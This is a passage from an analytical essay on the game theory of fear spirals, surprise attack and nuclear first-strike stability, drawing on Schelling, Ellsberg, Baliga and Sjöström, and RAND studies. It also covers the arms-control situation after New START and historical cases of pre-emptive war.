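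Suspicion spreads in this way only if each side is unsure about the other. Suppose everyone knows that South's *h* is 0.6, which gives South a threshold of 31 per cent. If South fears only the 2.8 per cent of Norths that would attack in any case, it holds back. North can work this out, and so has nothing to fear from South. Joint attack is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. Baliga and Sjöström found the same for arms races, where no contagion can occur if both governments know one side's preferences.

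### When both sides are almost sure

In these examples, the two sides' payoffs are independent. That seems reasonable when the payoffs depend on a leader's ambitions or political troubles. But the two sides may also be estimating the same thing, such as how well a surprise attack with current missiles would work. Carlsson and van Damme studied this kind of doubt in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error.

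Van Damme and Carlsson proved that tiny errors can decide the outcome when two players have two choices each. As the errors shrink towards zero, only the "risk-dominant" equilibrium remains. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is roughly the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. In Schelling's table, a side that sees a 50 per cent chance of attack should attack if its threshold, 1 − *h*, is below 50 per cent. Doubt therefore leads to attack if *h* is above one half and to peace if it is below. Schelling's own example, with *h* at 0.5, is exactly at the boundary.

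Suppose *h* is 0.6 and each side's estimate may be wrong by up to 0.01. Both sides can be certain that peace is better than a successful surprise attack. But if North's estimate is 0.60, South's might be 0.62. If it were, South would have to allow that North's might be 0.64, and so on. After about twenty steps the chain reaches 1, above which a side would attack whatever it expected the other to do. So both sides know that peace is best, but this is not common knowledge, which would require each side to know that the other knows it, to know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

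To see why the dividing line is one half, suppose each side attacks if its estimate of *h* is above some cutoff. A side whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a 50 per cent chance of attack. It must also be indifferent between attacking and holding back at the cutoff, and with a 50 per cent chance of attack it is indifferent only if *h* is 0.5. The full argument also requires some possible values of *h* at which holding back is always best. In Schelling's table these are values below 0, where striking first is a disadvantage.

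This result supports but also limits Schelling's assumption that the two sides will trust each other to choose peace. Small doubts leave peace as the only reasonable outcome below one half but rule it out above one half, even though both sides can see that peace would be better for them.

### Why more weapons can help or harm

Governments often argue that building more weapons makes war less likely by making it more destructive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) examined this argument with a global game in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. Two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a war. A group may have a predatory motive, which is the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent, and a pre-emptive motive, which is the wish not to be attacked first by an aggressive one.

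Let *F* be the value of a successful surprise attack, *W* the value of simultaneous attack and *S* the value of being surprised. If both groups know all the payoffs, peace is possible as long as it is worth at least *F*. If each has slight private doubts, equally armed groups can keep the peace only if it is worth more than

*F* + *W* − *S*.

With Schelling's payoffs this is *h* + 0 + *h*, so peace, worth 1, requires *h* to be below one half, as before.

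More weapons on both sides reduce *F*, *W* and *S*, because every kind of war becomes more destructive. If both groups know the payoffs, only the fall in *F* matters, so more weapons always deter. When they are unsure of the payoffs, more weapons can do harm if *S* falls much faster than *F* and *W*. In the following example, peace is worth 10.

| Weapons on each side | *F* | *W* | *S* | *F* + *W* − *S* |
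|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| More | 5 | 0 | −7 | 12 |
| Very many | −20 | −22 | −24 | −18 |

Peace is better than a surprise attack in every row, so peace is always possible if both groups know the payoffs. Under doubt, peace fails in the middle row, where the extra weapons have made a surprise attack slightly less tempting but being surprised much worse.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel concluded that weapons of intermediate power, such as semi-automatic guns, may destabilise a peace that nuclear weapons would protect. Their conclusion about nuclear weapons depends on the assumption that the gap between *W* and *S* is smallest when stocks are very large, because destruction is then much the same whoever strikes first. That assumption would not have held for 2,000 bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Such a force is highly destructive, but its owner would lose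 a great deal in a surprise attack, as in the middle row.

They also found that unequal strength can sometimes help keep the peace. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so both have less reason to pre-empt. The weaker group must still have enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack. If both sides knew the payoffs, inequality would only make peace harder, by increasing the stronger group's temptation to attack.

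### When fear makes a government back down

In the cases described so far, a government that expects aggression has more reason to be aggressive itself. In the game of Chicken, the opposite is true. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who is convinced that the other will not swerve has more reason to swerve, because a crash is worse than losing face.

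Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, covered both cases with the payoffs from their arms race. If the other side is aggressive with probability *p*, the gain from being aggressive instead of peaceful is

μ − *c* + (*d* − μ)*p*.

This gain rises with *p* if *d* is larger than μ, that is, if a government would lose more by being caught unprepared than it could gain by exploiting a peaceful rival. Fear then provokes aggression. If μ is larger, this gain falls with *p*, and fear deters aggression.

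Two sides of the same conflict may respond differently to violence. Baliga and Sjöström cite studies by Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, modelled a territorial dispute to find out when fear provokes a challenge and when it deters one. Each side can leave the boundary alone or make a challenge it can't take back, such as sending in troops. If only one side challenges, the other can concede or fight, but if both do, they fight. When the sides are equally matched and care more about keeping their own land than about gaining more, fear provokes challenges if war does fairly little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and deters them otherwise.

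By this test, the Cold War looks like a series of games of Chicken, since a nuclear war would have been extremely destructive. Baliga and Sjöström repeat a story in which Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". He was relying on fear to restrain the Americans.

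The same model explains why making war more destructive doesn't always reduce the risk of conflict. When war would do little damage, increasing the damage makes each side willing to concede more, which makes challenges more tempting and conflict more likely. Once war would be so destructive that a challenged side would give up everything, any further increase only makes challengers more cautious.

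These results assume that a side can avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the players instead feared a surprise attack that led automatically to conflict, fear could provoke aggression when war would be very damaging and striking first gave a large advantage. For example, as long as Soviet leaders could avoid war by giving way over Berlin, American threats might have made them more cautious. But if they had believed that American bombers were about to take off whatever they did, giving way would no longer have protected them, and the same threats could have given them a reason to strike.

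Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap* considers a small country that does not know whether its powerful rival is greedy or fearful. A greedy rival attacks if the country is probably unarmed, and a fearful one attacks if the country probably has dangerous weapons. Suppose a 30 per cent chance that the country is armed is enough to deter the greedy rival, while the fearful one attacks only if the chance is above 60 per cent. A secret weapons programme with a 40 per cent chance of success then deters both. If inspectors revealed whether the country was armed, one of the two types would have a reason to attack. More accurate information would make war more likely here, whereas in the fear spiral it could have prevented one.

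### When talk can stop the spiral

Two governments that would go to war only because each doubts the other's motives might try telling each other that they want peace. Aumann's objection applies here too, since an aggressive government would send the same reassuring message as a peaceful one. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk works, provided that few governments are certain to build weapons.

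Each government announces either "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides whether to build. The announcement is not binding and has no direct consequences. In the equilibrium, governments with moderately low building costs say "Hawk", while those with the lowest costs and the large majority with higher costs say "Dove".

- If both say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it is not one of the governments that would build in any case.
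- If only one says "Hawk", both build.
- If both say "Dove", the governments with the lowest costs build and the rest do not.

A government with a moderately low cost of arming mainly wants to know what its rival will do, so it admits to being tough. Sending a "Hawk" message removes its doubt about the rival's response, so it avoids being caught unarmed. The most aggressive governments care only about keeping the rival unarmed, so they pretend to be peaceful.

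The admissions stop fear from spreading. When both governments say "Dove", each can rule out that the other has a moderately low cost. Fear had spread through governments with such costs, from the most aggressive few to everyone else.

In the earlier example with costs from 0 to 1,000, every government built if the two could not talk. If they can talk, about 7.6 per cent of governments have costs low enough to send a false "Dove" message, 2.4 per cent say "Hawk" and 90 per cent say "Dove" sincerely. After two "Dove" messages, a sincere government sees a 7.8 per cent chance that the other is lying, so not building carries an expected loss of about 97. It also gives up a gain of about 2 from building alone. Building would cost it at least 100, so it does not build. Talking therefore raises the chance that neither government builds from zero to 81 per cent.

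Some sincere governments will be deceived. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British one, without intending to respect the limit. They showed that no form of talk can remove this danger without making an arms race certain, because an aggressive government will not reveal itself.

Talk may also fail. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody pays attention to the messages, and another in which talk prevents an arms race only about half the time. If the first-strike advantage is so large that many governments would attack a peaceful rival, reassurance has little value. Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk about motives also can't solve the problem of false alarms, because a government may be quite sure that its rival wants peace and still fear that a faulty radar will lead the rival to attack.

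### How an extremist can start one

Public messages can also make matters worse. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist to one of the two countries. Everyone knows the extremist wants that country to be aggressive. The extremist has no weapons and can only make a public provocation or stay silent, but knows how willing the country's leader is to act aggressively.

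The extremist provokes a leader only if that leader is wavering and would become aggressive out of fear, because any other leader will be aggressive or peaceful regardless. The rival country understands this, so when it sees a provocation, it expects the wavering leader to turn aggressive and prepares to respond. Those preparations give the leader the reason for fear that the extremist wanted.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an extremist's silence is alarming too, because it may mean that the leader needs no encouragement to be aggressive. Both countries are therefore more aggressive than they would be without an extremist, whether or not there is a provocation.

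In the earlier arms race with costs up to 1,500, each government built with a probability of 0.8 per cent. If one country has an extremist and both governments pay attention to what the extremist does, the probability rises to 69 per cent in the extremist's country and 58 per cent in the other.

Both governments would be better off ignoring the extremist, and there is an equilibrium in which they do. But if each expects the other to react, neither gains by being the only one to ignore the provocation. A leader who fails to respond may also look weak and lose office. Baliga and Sjöström showed that if this political penalty is large enough, and some conditions on the range of costs hold, the peaceful equilibrium disappears.

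They had India and Pakistan in mind. In December 2001, militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. They interpret the provocation as having served militants who were under pressure from their own government.

A hawkish extremist has no such power in a game of Chicken, because a provocation that made the rival more aggressive would make the extremist's own leader back down. In that game, a pacifist can influence events instead. A peace rally can signal that the leader will give way, but it also emboldens the other side, so it may or may not make conflict less likely.

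### How much depends on the assumptions

In the surprise-attack example, a small change in the payoffs can greatly change how many sides attack. If the loss from being surprised is 0.49, the share of sides that attack can settle at 12.5 per cent, but if the loss is 0.51, every side attacks. No government could measure its rival's payoffs this precisely, so the model can't predict whether a particular crisis would end in war.

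The spread of payoffs matters just as much. Suppose 2.8 per cent of sides would always attack, as before, but all the others have an *h* between 0.60 and 0.70. Fear of the 2.8 per cent isn't enough to make any of the others attack, so the spiral never starts. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their result requires substantial uncertainty about payoffs, with enough governments at every level for fear to spread. They contrast their model with an earlier one by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which states are either greedy or want only security. If greedy states are rare in Kydd's model, the others have no reason to arm.

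Global games need far less uncertainty, but they depend on the doubts being private. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin list the criticism that public information can bring back several equilibria. If North and South both watch the same missile test and each knows that the other did, they may share enough knowledge to make peace possible again, even with *h* above one half. The rule for choosing between equilibria also becomes less reliable with more players or choices. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the theory to any number of both, and shows that the surviving outcome may then depend on fine details of the errors. A government in a crisis usually has more than two choices, since it can also put forces on alert, disperse its bombers or wait an hour.

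In most of these models, each side also makes only one decision, at the same time as the other. Real governments can watch what a rival does, learn from it, and consider what will happen later. In their 2019 paper, Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which two sides can challenge each other over territory in two successive periods. If they care only about the present, each has a 20 per cent probability of challenging in the first period, which gives a 4 per cent chance of conflict. If they care equally about both periods, neither challenges in the first, because each can see that a rival who loses land now will be more aggressive later.

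This kind of foresight gives some reason for optimism about slow rivalries over borders or weapons, but it protects less against a nuclear first strike. A government that expects to lose most of its weapons within the hour may see nothing to gain by waiting.

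## The advantage of striking first and how to reduce it

The models above represent the temptation to strike first as a single number, the first-strike advantage *h*. In practice, this advantage depends on which weapons the two sides own and where they keep them. It is largest when each side's weapons could destroy the other's but would not survive an attack themselves.

Weapons that favor striking first lower the threshold belief, which is how likely a government must think an enemy attack is before attacking first becomes the better choice. These weapons do not set off a fear spiral alone, but they make a weaker alarm or a smaller private doubt enough to reach that threshold. Governments can't rule out every false alarm or prove their motives to a rival, but they can choose weapons that make a false alarm or a misread motive less likely to start a war.

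### Protecting weapons instead of cities

In chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he turns to policy, Schelling argues that a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He illustrates this with gunfighters and with a comparison of 200 safe bombers and 2,000 exposed ones. Equal forces are neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition.

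Defending the American bombers may deter a first strike better than defending cities. Nobody could hide Chicago or bury it in concrete, and an air defence with an even chance of saving the city from a large bomb would be little comfort. But a defence that saved a large fraction of the bombers might guarantee that retaliation would do unacceptable damage to a Soviet attacker. If defences forced the enemy to triple the size of its attack, it might simply send more bombers against Chicago, but a larger attack on the bomber bases would be harder to sneak past the warning system.

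Schelling also sorted weapons by how much their owner gains from using them early. At one extreme is a well-hidden weapon that could devastate a country but is too inaccurate to destroy protected missiles. Its owner loses nothing by waiting. At the other extreme is a weapon that can destroy enemy missiles on the ground but could not survive an attack. Its owner has to use it early, and the rival knows this. Most weapons fall in between, so Schelling suggested that negotiators start with the most vulnerable ones.

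Schelling thought missile submarines might be close to the ideal if they proved hard to find, and that the United States should want both sides to have them because Soviet vulnerability was dangerous. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union found a method first, but he suggested hoping that the search would fail.

This reasoning leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that weapons that threaten civilians are safer than weapons that threaten missiles. Schelling compared the arrangement to the ancient practice of exchanging hostages. He even followed the strategist Bernard Brodie in suggesting that bombs with heavy radioactive fallout could strengthen deterrence. The argument concerns only the chance of war, but if deterrence failed, such weapons would make the war far worse.

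### When more missiles make a first strike harder

Schelling described a case in which a larger arms race leaves both sides safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. Aiming one missile at every target halves the number that survive. The table shows how many missiles an attacker needs to reduce the survivors to 100.

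| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Attacking missiles needed | Attacking missiles per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

In general, an attacker needs *N* × log₂(*N*/100) missiles to strike a defender that has *N*. If each side has 200, a side that secretly built a few more could hope to strike with impunity. If each has 800, the attacker would need three times as many as its rival, and it would be hard to build that many in secret. A treaty that allowed more missiles could therefore be more stable than one that allowed fewer.

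Schelling called this picture too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes that the attacker can't see which targets it has already hit, and so can't save its remaining missiles for the others. It also assumes one warhead per missile. If each missile carries ten, an attacker needs only 240 missiles to deliver the 2,400 warheads in the last row. If two sides had 800 such missiles each, whichever struck first could reduce the other to 100 and keep 560 in reserve.

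The Soviet Union came close to having such a force. In 1983 its 308 SS-18 missiles could carry ten warheads each, nearly three for every American missile in a silo. The United States could still have retaliated because it also had about 5,200 warheads on submarines.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

A change in weapons can affect several payoffs at once. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, set out a way to keep track of them. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared three outcomes for each side: no nuclear war, striking first and being struck first. Attacking is the better choice when *q*, the chance that the other side will attack, is above

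(no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first).

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It differs slightly from Schelling's 1 − *h* because Ellsberg assumed that a side that decides to attack always strikes first. With Schelling's payoffs and *h* at 0.5, Ellsberg's formula gives a threshold of one third instead of one half.

The next table applies the formula to one side, South, with invented payoffs. Each row after the first changes a single payoff.

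| Change | No war | South strikes first | South is struck first | South's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −80 | −100 | 80% |
| North's weapons become harder to destroy | 0 | **−95** | −100 | 95% |
| South could withstand an attack better | 0 | −80 | **−85** | 94% |
| Peace becomes more valuable to South | **50** | −80 | −100 | 87% |
| South is losing a smaller war | **−50** | −80 | −100 | 60% |

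If being struck first is no worse than striking first, the threshold is 100 per cent, and fear of being attacked never makes attacking worthwhile. The last row shows that a country can also become dangerous without any change in its weapons, if a defeat or an uprising leaves it with less to lose.

North can also lower *q*, South's fear of an attack, by persuading South that it does not intend to attack. South's threshold stays the same, but *q* falls further below it.

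Ellsberg also suggested measuring the gap between the value of waiting and the value of attacking. With the payoffs in the first row and a 10 per cent chance of attack, waiting is worth −10 and attacking −80, a gap of 70. This gap shows how much South's payoffs could change before it attacked, whereas the threshold shows how much its fear could rise. Ellsberg expected leaders to take more care to avoid accidents and hasty decisions when the gap was large.

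He used the method to question a plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe, which supporters expected to deter the Soviet Union by adding to American retaliation. A Soviet first strike could destroy most of the missiles on the ground, so they might lower the Soviet payoff from striking first only from −80 to −82. All of them would be available for an American first strike, so they might lower the Soviet payoff from being struck first from −100 to −130. The Soviet threshold would then fall from 80 to 63 per cent. The missiles would also make a first strike more attractive to the United States, giving Soviet leaders more reason to expect one.

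Ellsberg added that the reciprocal fear Schelling described matters most when both sides have low thresholds. If only South's threshold is low, North can be sure of its own restraint and try to reassure South, but if both are low, each has to worry that a small fright will lead the other to strike.

### An index of first-strike stability

Traditional measures of deterrence compared a Soviet attack with continued peace. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) argued that leaders in a crisis might instead compare striking first with waiting and being struck. Their RAND group, led by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, turned this second comparison into an index.

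The group measured damage as the share of a country's people, industry and other assets that the war would destroy. The cost of a war to one side is

*C* = (damage to itself) + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side).

The weight of 0.3 reflects an assumption that leaders care more about limiting damage to their own country than about harming the enemy. If *C*₁ is a side's cost when it strikes first and *C*₂ its cost when the other does, the index is

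(*C*₁/*C*₂ for one side) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the other).

An index of 1 means that neither side reduces its costs by striking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side could avoid most of its costs by doing so.

Suppose two equal powers keep most of their missiles in the open. Whichever strikes first suffers 50 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent. The attacker's cost is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.56, and the victim's is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.95. The ratio of these costs is 0.59 for each side, so the index is about 0.35. If both move most of their missiles to submarines, the attacker might suffer 75 per cent damage instead. The two costs become 0.81 and 0.875, and the index rises to about 0.86. Striking first would now leave the attacker worse off than before and only slightly better off than its victim, so neither side has much reason to start a war.

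Kent and colleagues judged that the American and Soviet forces of 1988 were not overly unstable. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. Cuts might even reduce stability. If a country replaced ten submarines with two, for example, an enemy would have only two to find.

The index leaves out fear, confusion and misread signals, so advice based on it can be incomplete. The index improves when submarines leave port or bombers disperse during a crisis, because fewer are then exposed to attack. But the rival may mistake these movements for preparations to strike. Weapons that are already safe from attack in peacetime avoid this problem.

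### Why partial missile defences can be dangerous

President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 that the United States build defences that could stop Soviet missiles in flight. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences on either side would generally make the nuclear balance less stable, although some supporters of Reagan's proposal had argued that defences would make it more stable.

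In a simplified example, each side has 500 silos, each holding a missile with three warheads, and another 1,000 warheads on submarines. Each warhead destroys one silo, and each interceptor stops one warhead.

| Interceptors on each side | Warheads that hit the side striking first | Warheads that can hit the side struck first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

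Without defences, the attacker uses 500 warheads to destroy the silos, and the victim retaliates with 1,000 from its submarines. Both countries would be in ruins. In the middle row, the attacker fires its 1,500 land-based warheads at the silos. The victim stops 1,000, but the other 500 destroy every silo. The victim then fires its 1,000 submarine warheads, and the attacker intercepts them all. The attacker still has 1,000 warheads at sea, and the victim has no interceptors left. The country that strikes first therefore escapes retaliation and can destroy the other. In the last row, neither side can hurt the other, whoever strikes first, but to reach that level of defence both would have to pass through the dangerous stage in the middle row.

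Kent and Thaler thought a small defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without upsetting the balance. They judged that the first phase of the American plan went beyond that level.

### Hiding, inspecting and reassuring

A concrete silo protects a missile by forcing an attacker to aim precisely and perhaps use several warheads, which reduces the gain from surprise. Silos work less well as missiles become more accurate. A mobile launcher doesn't have to withstand a hit if the attacker can't find it. Schelling expected that governments might one day have to rely on movement and concealment for this reason.

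Concealment conflicts with inspection. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each superpower could photograph the other's territory from the air and check for preparations to attack. Schelling liked the idea of letting a rival see that no attack was coming, which lowers *q*. But inspectors who watched every missile would also learn where to aim. High winds had once grounded much of the B-36 bomber fleet, then the main American retaliatory force. Soviet inspectors on the scene would have known that their country had a few days to attack at little risk.

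In a crisis, a government that isn't planning an attack wants inspectors to find evidence of its innocence quickly, whereas treaty inspectors usually look for evidence of cheating. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Aumann's objection to promises of peace also applies to hotline messages, but a hotline may clear up confusion about an accident, such as an explosion at the sender's own base. Schelling thought that to stop two bomber fleets already in the air, leaders would need a plan for turning them back in stages without exposing either side, and a way to prove that they were following it.

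He therefore recommended building inspection systems larger than their everyday work required. Inspectors sent to monitor a nuclear test ban, for instance, might have the radios, transport and training to confirm a withdrawal of forces in an emergency.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Advance notice of missile tests makes each side less likely to expect an attack, but it does not protect weapons on the ground.

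Limits on warheads can increase or reduce stability. A limit on the number each missile carries makes a first strike less efficient, because an attacker can no longer destroy several missiles with one. A limit on the total may not help if each side keeps its most vulnerable weapons and scraps its submarines. Cheating also gives a larger advantage when totals are very low. Fifty hidden missiles matter little if each side has 1,000, but they could decide a war if each has 20.

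Two governments can sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, pointed to bomber patrols that stayed behind lines the other side could recognise, and to a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted some time without a signed agreement. Each side held back because it expected that the other would otherwise stop holding back. Such understandings work best with simple rules, such as no tests at all, because each side can see at once whether the other has broken them.

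These measures also depend on the rival understanding their purpose. A government might spend heavily on protecting its missiles so it could wait longer before using them. If its rival saw only a rising military budget, the spending could increase the fear it was meant to reduce. Schelling warned that technology could also undo the reasoning behind them. A satellite that gives a defender early warning may help an attacker identify targets a year later.

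### Why governments still want weapons that threaten missiles

If deterrence fails, each enemy missile destroyed on the ground may save a city. This is the argument for damage limitation, and it may persuade a government that expects war for reasons other than mutual fear. But weapons that can destroy missiles on the ground also lower the rival's threshold for striking first, so they may make war more likely.

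Alliances can also give a country a reason to want the ability to strike first. The United States promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe. Its threat would be more believable if it could destroy much of the Soviet force first, because the American president would then be risking fewer American cities. Schelling recognised the objection that two invulnerable forces might deter only each other, leaving allies exposed. He replied that the threat of a smaller nuclear strike could still be credible. It might even be more credible than before, because a rival with safe weapons would be less likely to mistake such a strike for the start of an all-out attack. He did not claim that a war of limited strikes would stay limited.

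*Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) argues that analysts had exaggerated the conflict between stability and protecting allies. Neither superpower was close to being able to disarm the other, so an American threat depended mainly on the will to strike Soviet territory at all. A threat to hit a naval base or a power grid would probably put as much pressure on Soviet leaders as a threat to hit some missile silos.

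Davis, a RAND researcher, was more worried by plans to destroy an enemy's leaders and command posts. These plans are more likely to succeed in a first strike than in retaliation, so officers told to make them work may come to see striking first as a military requirement, even if their government made the plans purely for deterrence.

Davis doubted that calculations of surviving warheads could explain most decisions to strike. He wrote short fictional scenarios of how leaders might make such a decision and compared them with psychological research. In the scenarios, desperation and fatalism mattered more than careful comparison of payoffs. A leader might decide that total war was inevitable, or that going first offered the only chance of survival, however small. Invented scenarios can't show how common such thinking would be, but they do suggest that safer weapons are not enough unless leaders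 know about them and believe they are safer. Davis recommended constantly reminding leaders that even a first strike could not save their country.

### The balance after New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, but the inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that the two countries now had no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades, and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

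Russia had offered to keep to the limits for a year if the United States did the same. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant published when the six months were up, said that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way. In July the Russian ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and make some aircraft nuclear-capable again. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026) reported his remarks for Russian state media, so they are better evidence of what Moscow says it fears than of American plans.

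The location of the extra warheads would matter more than their number. An attacker that aims two warheads at a silo uses two to destroy one if the missile inside carries a single warhead, but two to destroy three if it carries three, which makes a first strike more advantageous. Extra warheads on submarines create no such target, though a rival may still worry about how many could be aimed at its own silos.

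On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared at a summit in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the nuclear pledge as a repeat of one that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made 41 years earlier. The declaration might slightly lower each side's expectation of attack, but it does not make any weapons less vulnerable to a first strike.

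Satellite images published in 2021 showed about 300 new missile silos under construction in China. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each would need about 600, nearly two fifths of the warheads New START allowed the United States to deploy, and would have to hit empty silos along with full ones. The silos therefore make it harder to disarm China. But they are also fixed targets, which gives China a reason to prepare to launch on warning, and accurate missiles based in them could threaten American silos.

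American missile defence policy has moved towards the case that worried Kent and Thaler. Earlier administrations intended their defences against long-range missiles mainly for small attacks, such as one by North Korea. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a shield, later named Golden Dome, that would also counter attacks by major powers and include interceptors in space. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the existing defence at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, which would stop about 24 warheads. That could not protect the United States from a full Russian attack, but Russian and Chinese planners have to consider how many of their surviving warheads it might stop after an American first strike, and how large it might become.

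pimpale argues that artificial intelligence could make defence far cheaper, allowing thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. This is speculation on a personal blog, and no country has built anything on that scale. A related concern is that better sensors, with AI to sort through what they detect, could reveal mobile launchers and submarines that now survive by hiding.

Finding most of a country's missile submarines would not be enough to prevent retaliation. Suppose ten are at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is only 35 per cent, and a single survivor could carry dozens of warheads. The attacker would also have to sink them at almost the same moment, before any could fire. But if one breakthrough exposed the whole fleet, the chances would no longer be independent,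 and all ten could be lost together.

A government can't measure how well a rival's secret sensors work, so it may fear a breakthrough in detecting its weapons long before one exists. If it responds by building quieter submarines or decoys, that fear could become a self-defeating prophecy. Planning to launch sooner would instead give the rival a new reason to be afraid.

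## Whether states have gone to war because they feared attack

The strategists who worried about nuclear first strikes in the 1950s and 1960s saw a precedent in 1914. They believed that Europe's great powers had slid into a war none of them wanted, because each was afraid to let the others get ready first.

### The mobilisations of 1914

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote that European armies in 1914 depended on reservists, who travelled to the border by rail on timetables that planners had worked out years before. A country that started a few days late might have to fight before its army had assembled. Stopping the trains halfway would leave the army in disorder, so a government could not easily reverse a mobilization it had ordered as a precaution. Schelling called the advantage of acting quickly the "premium on haste" and thought it the most dangerous feature that military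 forces could have.

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. The next day the Russian tsar, Nicholas II, approved a general mobilisation, then cancelled it after a telegram from the German emperor. His ministers and generals warned him that calling up only the troops facing Austria would disrupt a full mobilisation later, and on 30 July he ordered the full one. Germany's plan for war with Russia began with an attack on Russia's ally France through Belgium, where German troops had to seize the fortress city of Liège within days. Germany therefore could not mobilise and wait. On 31 July it demanded that Russia stop mobilising, and the next day it declared war on Russia.

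If the timetables drove these decisions, each government's precautions alarmed the others, which had to respond before they could find out what the precautions meant. Schelling's first game does not include this condition.

The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, objects that this version of 1914 is a caricature. He writes that most historians now see the war as the result of deliberate political choices. On 5 and 6 July, more than three weeks before the Russian mobilisation, German leaders promised to support Austria against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Some German generals had a motive for preventive war that did not come from railway timetables, because they wanted to fight before Russia completed an expansion of its army, due in 1917.

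The RAND study *Striking First* lists Germany's war against Russia in 1914 among eight preventive wars between major powers since 1792, and also names the July crisis as a classic case of pre-emption. The two explanations can be combined, since political decisions may have brought the governments close to war and mobilisation plans may then have left them too little time to avoid it. Biggs tests this by asking what would have happened if the plans had allowed another month. The delay would only have postponed the war if German leaders wanted one before 1917 in any case, but it might have kept the peace if they hoped Russia would back down. Historians still disagree about what they wanted.

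### Counting pre-emptive wars

The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for other cases in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He went through the wars between states since 1816 and counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker's main motive was to avoid an attack that it expected soon, rather than greed or fear of the more distant future. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He noted that even in these wars the attackers had other motives.

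In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. American leaders said they had no designs on China, but Mao Zedong did not believe them. He sent an army into Korea, and China was soon fighting the war with the United States that he had feared. This looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy, though Mao also wanted to save a communist ally and might have intervened even if he had trusted the Americans.

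In 1967, a false warning of an Israeli attack helped to cause one. In mid-May, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Egypt's ally Syria. Egypt responded by moving its army into the Sinai desert, next to Israel, and closing a strait that Israeli shipping used. Israel called up its reserves but could not keep them from their civilian jobs for long, and it attacked Egypt on 5 June. Within a week it had defeated Syria as well.

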